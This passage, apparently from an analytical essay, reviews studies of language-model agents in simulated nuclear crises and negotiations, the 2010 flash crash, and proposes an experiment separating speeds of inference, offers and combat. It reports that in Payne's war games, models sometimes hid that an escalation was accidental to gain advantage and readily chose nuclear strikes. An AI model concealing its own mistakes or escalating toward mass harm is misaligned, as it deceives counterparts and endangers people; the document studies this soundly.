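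The worst mistakes came close to deadlines. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and took an unfulfilled threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Claude expected a nuclear test at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened its cities with nuclear attack and won. In another, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then chose a series of nuclear strikes on turn 19, when Gemini was expecting a conventional offensive. The simulation, which sometimes replaces an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, turned these strikes into all-out nuclear war.

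Payne concludes that the models recognised danger signals but failed to use them in their forecasts. But better updating might not have been enough. Suppose an opponent is either always restrained or restrained only until the deadline approaches. Both types behave the same way for the first 18 turns, so even a perfect Bayesian would learn nothing from them about turn 19. Gemini needed a better initial estimate of how a losing side behaves when time runs out.

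The accidents also tested whether agents would clear up a misunderstanding. At nuclear levels, each action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going further than the model intended, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. That side could say so publicly, but in some games the models saw an advantage in letting the opponent think the escalation was deliberate. Two agents that exchange fire by accident, as Altmann and Sauer fear, might therefore not explain themselves even if they had plenty of time.

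### No concessions, and the effect of a deadline

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any turn. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents also seldom backed down when threatened, reducing their level after only a quarter of the 268 actions at nuclear levels.

Payne finds it alarming that the models made no concessions, and suggests that training may have made them unable to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules of the game may explain much of this behavior. The side that chose the higher level gained territory at the other's expense, and a large enough lead won outright. The models had no way to propose a division of the territory, and a peaceful ending earned them nothing extra. Because the game offered no deal that left both sides better off, it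 can't show whether the models would accept one.

The games with deadlines were shorter and, for GPT-5.2, much more intense. The nine games without a deadline lasted 21.6 turns on average, and the 12 with a deadline lasted 11.1. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit. GPT-5.2's typical peak rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 under a deadline, while Claude's stayed at about 850 in both.

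A deadline shortens a game automatically, so the difference in length means little. The difference in intensity is more interesting, but the scenarios with deadlines also had more desperate stories. In one, the leaders were told that the side that hesitated would face annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's, although he thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios for time pressure to be the likelier cause. A deadline also limits how many turns the models can learn from, without making them learn, bargain or fight any faster within a turn.

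Payne also suggests that believing an opponent can speed up escalation. When Claude played against a copy of itself, each side found the other's threats credible, both escalated quickly, and the game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond a warning that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Each pair played only one game, and the most likely explanation is that the two models behave differently when they believe their opponent's statements.

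### Bargaining with private information

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand for a product bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment, and each round of delay reduced the value of the deal. The prompts gave the models the payoffs and the initial probabilities, but no instructions on what to offer or how to revise their beliefs.

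The models agreed in 98.9 per cent of negotiations, after an average of 2.98 rounds. Fully rational players who update by Bayes' rule would have needed 1.25. The delay wasted between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gains, depending on how patient the two sides were.

The buyer's private information seems to affect only the buyer's own profit from a contract, which makes this a case of independent values, where the two sides should in theory settle quickly. The models did settle, but more slowly than the theory predicts, and better reasoning didn't make them quicker. The most capable models took 3.25 rounds and the least capable 2.75. The extra rounds were useful, since efficiency was 98.9 per cent for the most capable models and 91 per cent for the least capable. The least capable models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19 per cent of cases, while the most capable never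 accepted one.

The loss from delay depends on the discount Liang and Xu assumed for each round. They describe this assumption as a stress test, not an estimate of how impatient firms are. If a round took ten seconds and a firm discounted the future at 5 per cent a year, two extra rounds would reduce the deal's value to the firm by about 0.000003 per cent. In a conflict, the damage done during each round would matter far more than discounting. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompts, the language models bargained for longer, as the costly-process models predict for players who lose little by waiting.

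These results don't measure how far the models' updating departs from Bayes' rule. If a seller takes three rounds, that number doesn't show whether it misread the buyer's refusals or read them correctly and then conceded too little.

Measures of concessions have a similar problem. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses the format of eBay's Best Offer system, in which buyer and seller take turns naming a price, and records how patient the models are and how quickly they concede. But a model that cuts its price by a tenth every round would concede at a steady rate without learning anything.

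*Who Should Know What?* (2026) comes closer to separating information from offers. A seller knows its cost and a buyer knows its value, each between 20 and 100. The researchers vary what the two know about each other (nothing, whether a profitable price exists, or everything), and separately allow them two, four or six messages. They test 15 pairs of costs and values, with each side making the first offer in turn.

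This lets us calculate exactly what a Bayesian would believe. For example, a seller with a cost of 60 should at first expect the buyer's value to be 60 on average. Once the seller knows that a profitable price exists, the value must lie between 60 and 100, so the average rises to 80. If a buyer that accepts any profitable price then refuses to pay 75, the average falls to 67.5. A refusal reveals less if the buyer might be holding out for a better price.

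However, the extra information comes before the bargaining starts, so the experiment doesn't vary how quickly the two sides learn from each other. Exchanging more messages also isn't the same as making offers at a higher rate, because nothing is destroyed while the agents wait for a reply.

### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 is a real case of automated systems in financial markets interacting faster than people could respond. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and securities regulators. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length and adds an analysis of individual trades. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of American shares.

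| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group's computer program begins to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 | The price has fallen by 5.1%, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remain; the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to its level before the fall |

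The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next, and if volume rose to 80,000, it would sell 7,200. It therefore sold faster as trading grew heavier, even when other sellers were producing much of the volume. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day. The program adjusted quickly to changes in volume, but volume was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb.

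High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, made the fall in prices worse by taking the last buy orders at each price before slower traders could reach them. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash. In a later version of the paper, they found that these firms' trading pattern didn't change as prices fell.

For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then held an auction to set a new opening price. In terms of war, the pause stopped the fighting while offers continued. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says that the pause gave traders time to supply the missing buy orders. CME has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, and we can't know what would have happened without it. But prices stabilised as soon as trading resumed, even though the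 original program was still selling. It continued until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The pause covered only the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders completed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The stock market had its own circuit breaker, but its threshold was unsuited to such a fast event. Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the SEC, testified that it didn't trigger. The Dow Jones index lost 573 points in five minutes, but at its lowest it was down 9.16 per cent on the previous day, which was not enough to halt trading.

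The crash shows that a stop of a few seconds can be long enough for a market full of automated traders to correct itself, but it is weak evidence about whether enemies would use those seconds to settle. An exchange can stop all its traders at the same moment. Two hostile agents have no such authority above them, and either could use a pause to strike first. Most of what some traders lost in the crash went to others, and prices recovered within the hour, whereas an attack destroys things that neither side gets back. Traders also see the same prices and usually want to trade with each other. They did not need to find out which of them was stronger, or to trust a rival to keep a bargain next year.

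### An experiment that would separate the speeds

None of these studies separately varies the speeds of learning, making offers and fighting. An experiment could do this with two agents playing a version of Fearon and Jin's model in which only one agent knows whether it is weak or strong. A central program would run the game on a simulated clock, so the time the agents take to compute an answer wouldn't matter. The program would also enforce any agreement, to keep commitment problems out of the first set of games.

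| Setting | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | An agent can use a report only a month after receiving it | It can use the report at once |
| Evidence | One harmless scouting report a month | One a day |
| Offers | One a month | One a day |
| Combat | A weak side lasts a year on average | It lasts five weeks |

These settings give 16 combinations. Faster combat would still bring some evidence sooner, because survival is a sign of strength. Adding games in which weak and strong sides collapse equally often would remove that effect.

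The researchers should run every combination twice, once with uncertainty about the costs of fighting and once with uncertainty about strength. Fearon and Jin's model predicts that faster offers will shorten wars far more when the uncertainty is about costs than when it is about strength. If faster offers shortened both kinds of war equally, the model would be a poor guide to how these agents behave.

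Before each offer, both the uninformed agent and a program applying Bayes' rule would state the probability that the opponent is strong. In the earlier thirteen-battle example, one battle that the opponent survives should raise this probability from 25 to about 28 per cent. Measured by the change in the logarithm of the odds, an agent that answers 40 per cent has reacted about four times as much as it should, and one that answers 26 per cent about a third as much. How much a refusal should change the probability depends on how the opponent decides, so the agents should first face scripted opponents that refuse with known probabilities. In some games, the agents should not be asked for the probability, in case stating it changes how they play.

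The experiment would need many more games than Payne's. In Fearon and Jin's insurgency case, moving from monthly to weekly offers raises the chance of war from 77 to 85 per cent. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 375 games at each offer rate to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Running that many games is practical, since Liang and Xu ran nearly 10,000 negotiations.

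The same set-up could test the effects of deadlines and pauses. The researchers could add a deadline to half of the games without changing the story. They could also pause the fighting at random moments but let offers continue, as the exchange did when it paused trading in 2010. In some of those games, one agent should be able to attack during the pause, because an enemy outside the laboratory could do the same.
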